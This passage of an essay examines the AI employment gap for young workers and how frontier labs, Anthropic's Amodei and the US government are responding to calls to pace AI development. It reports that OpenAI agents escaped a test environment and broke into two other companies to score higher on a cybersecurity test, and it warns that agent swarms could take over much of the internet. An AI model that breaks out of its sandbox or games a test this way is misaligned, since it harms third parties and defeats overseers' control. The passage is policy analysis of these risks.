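Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022, while in the other three fifths it had grown by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no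 widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), gives details that fit the argument about training. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing many more. Employment fell most where people use AI to take over tasks. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on what textbooks can teach, while experienced workers gained ground in those that rely on knowledge learned from practice and mentors. Beginners who aren't hired miss that practice. A beginner could in principle pay for his own training by accepting a lower wage, but so far the change has appeared mostly in employment, not in base pay.

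Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use. It is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. When they account for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the estimates are in the same direction but depend more on the method used.

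Other researchers have found similar falls, beginning in 2022, in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. ChatGPT was released at the end of November that year, so it cannot explain any fall that began earlier. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the figures in the 2025 version of the Canaries paper were not an early sign of AI displacing workers.

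Lambert and Schindler blame remote work rather than AI. This is plausible, because beginners learn less from colleagues they seldom meet, which makes them a worse investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they accounted for remote work and rising interest rates. But AI can do much of the work in many of the jobs that people can do from home, so the two causes are hard to separate completely.

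In September 2026 Wu reported no spike in unemployment among graduates. This is consistent with the 19 percent gap, because young people who can't get exposed jobs may take other ones, and employment in less exposed occupations did grow. If so, young people are suffering less than the gap might suggest. But firms' future supply of experienced staff depends on how many people are learning the exposed occupations, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

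The shortage of experienced workers could hardly have appeared yet, because a beginner not hired in 2023 would have had only about three years' experience by 2026. If firms notice in 2032 that they lack people with ten years' experience, they can start hiring beginners at once, but those beginners won't have ten years' experience until 2042.

### Why laboratories find it hard to slow down alone

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also delegate work to them. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also estimated, using its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* adds that Anthropic's typical engineer produced eight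 times as much code a day as two years earlier. In November the nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Researchers use the term *recursive self-improvement* for AI systems helping to build better AI systems. Engineers hand work to these systems one experiment or piece of code at a time, usually because it saves them work, and each company decides when to train its next model. If these decisions add up to systems that improve faster than people can study them, people could lose the ability to correct those systems. Most of the people at risk don't work for the companies making these decisions.

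A laboratory that slowed down on its own might lose customers to rivals, who could still build a dangerous system. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. Whether the comparison is right depends on what a laboratory would gain by racing while the others held back.

Suppose two laboratories each get 3 points if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 for slowing down while the other races. If racing alone is worth 4 points, each does better by racing whatever the other does. If racing alone is worth only 2, because a safe system later is better than winning with one that nobody can control, each will slow down if it is confident that the other will. They would then be like the conditional cooperators in Hauser's experiments, and reliable information about each other might be enough to end the race. Laboratory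 leaders have talked as if racing alone were worth 2, but a laboratory that valued it at 4 would have reason to say the same.

### Asking for a large decision

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

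A week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

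The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the open letter's argument as saying that no company or country can slow things down alone. The letter did not call for a pause. OpenAI endorsed it as a company and said that the world might need to pace AI at some point, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

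The signers were asking for a way to make a large decision later. Kahn's travellers had nobody to ask for this. But signing a letter doesn't commit anyone to giving anything up, so it has the same weakness as a pledge to pay for the train when nobody will collect the money.

Two months later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for the decision itself, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought that recursive self-improvement had made progress drastically faster since the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought calls for a slowdown in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about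 controlling powerful ones, but he believed that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan began with independent evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's. They would report incidents and check that the company was keeping its promises. Each laboratory would need this information before it could safely slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states, including China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he favoured checkpoints, where a model that reached a certain level of capability could be developed further only with evidence that it was safe.

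Competition law is an obstacle to the agreement between companies because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Caution is warranted because a limit on progress could protect the leading laboratories from rivals, as route licences protected airlines.

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse, but it would not stop AI systems from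 improving their successors inside the companies.

President Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". This amounts to valuing racing alone at 4 points, at least for a country. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development of AI. Amodei had given some grounds for this charge, because he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains, and said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

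### The accord and the pauses

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is a voluntary, single-page document that Trump described as self-policing. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, and accept outside audits and board oversight.

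Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. An auditor could help make a later agreement on pace believable, but none of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models.

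At the end of November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because its benefits were so great. Under his proposals, as described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and officials could block training that posed unacceptable risks. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

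Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company continued small research projects in the meantime. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, began to move more than 100 others, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and, as an experiment, promised not to use a new model to improve its successors for the first 14 days after training.

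The company gives something up by taking these steps, so they are better evidence of its intentions than a signature. But a laboratory that restrains itself alone is like a herdsman who keeps one cow off the shared pasture, so its restraint is likely to be modest.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argued that the 14-day wait was far too short. He supposed that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but in September Amodei had wanted an extra year or two. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, which is near the lower end of that range. Even these totals overstate the delay, because a company's researchers could keep working during each wait with the help of its older models.

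Amodei relies partly on a different incentive, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He wrote that when recruits tell a rival that they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, the rival becomes much more interested in that practice. If so, a laboratory benefits from restraint immediately and need not wait for a law. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with this. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that neither company has given its evaluators the full access of an employee, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Recruits can easily learn whether a laboratory admits evaluators, but not how much those evaluators are allowed to see.
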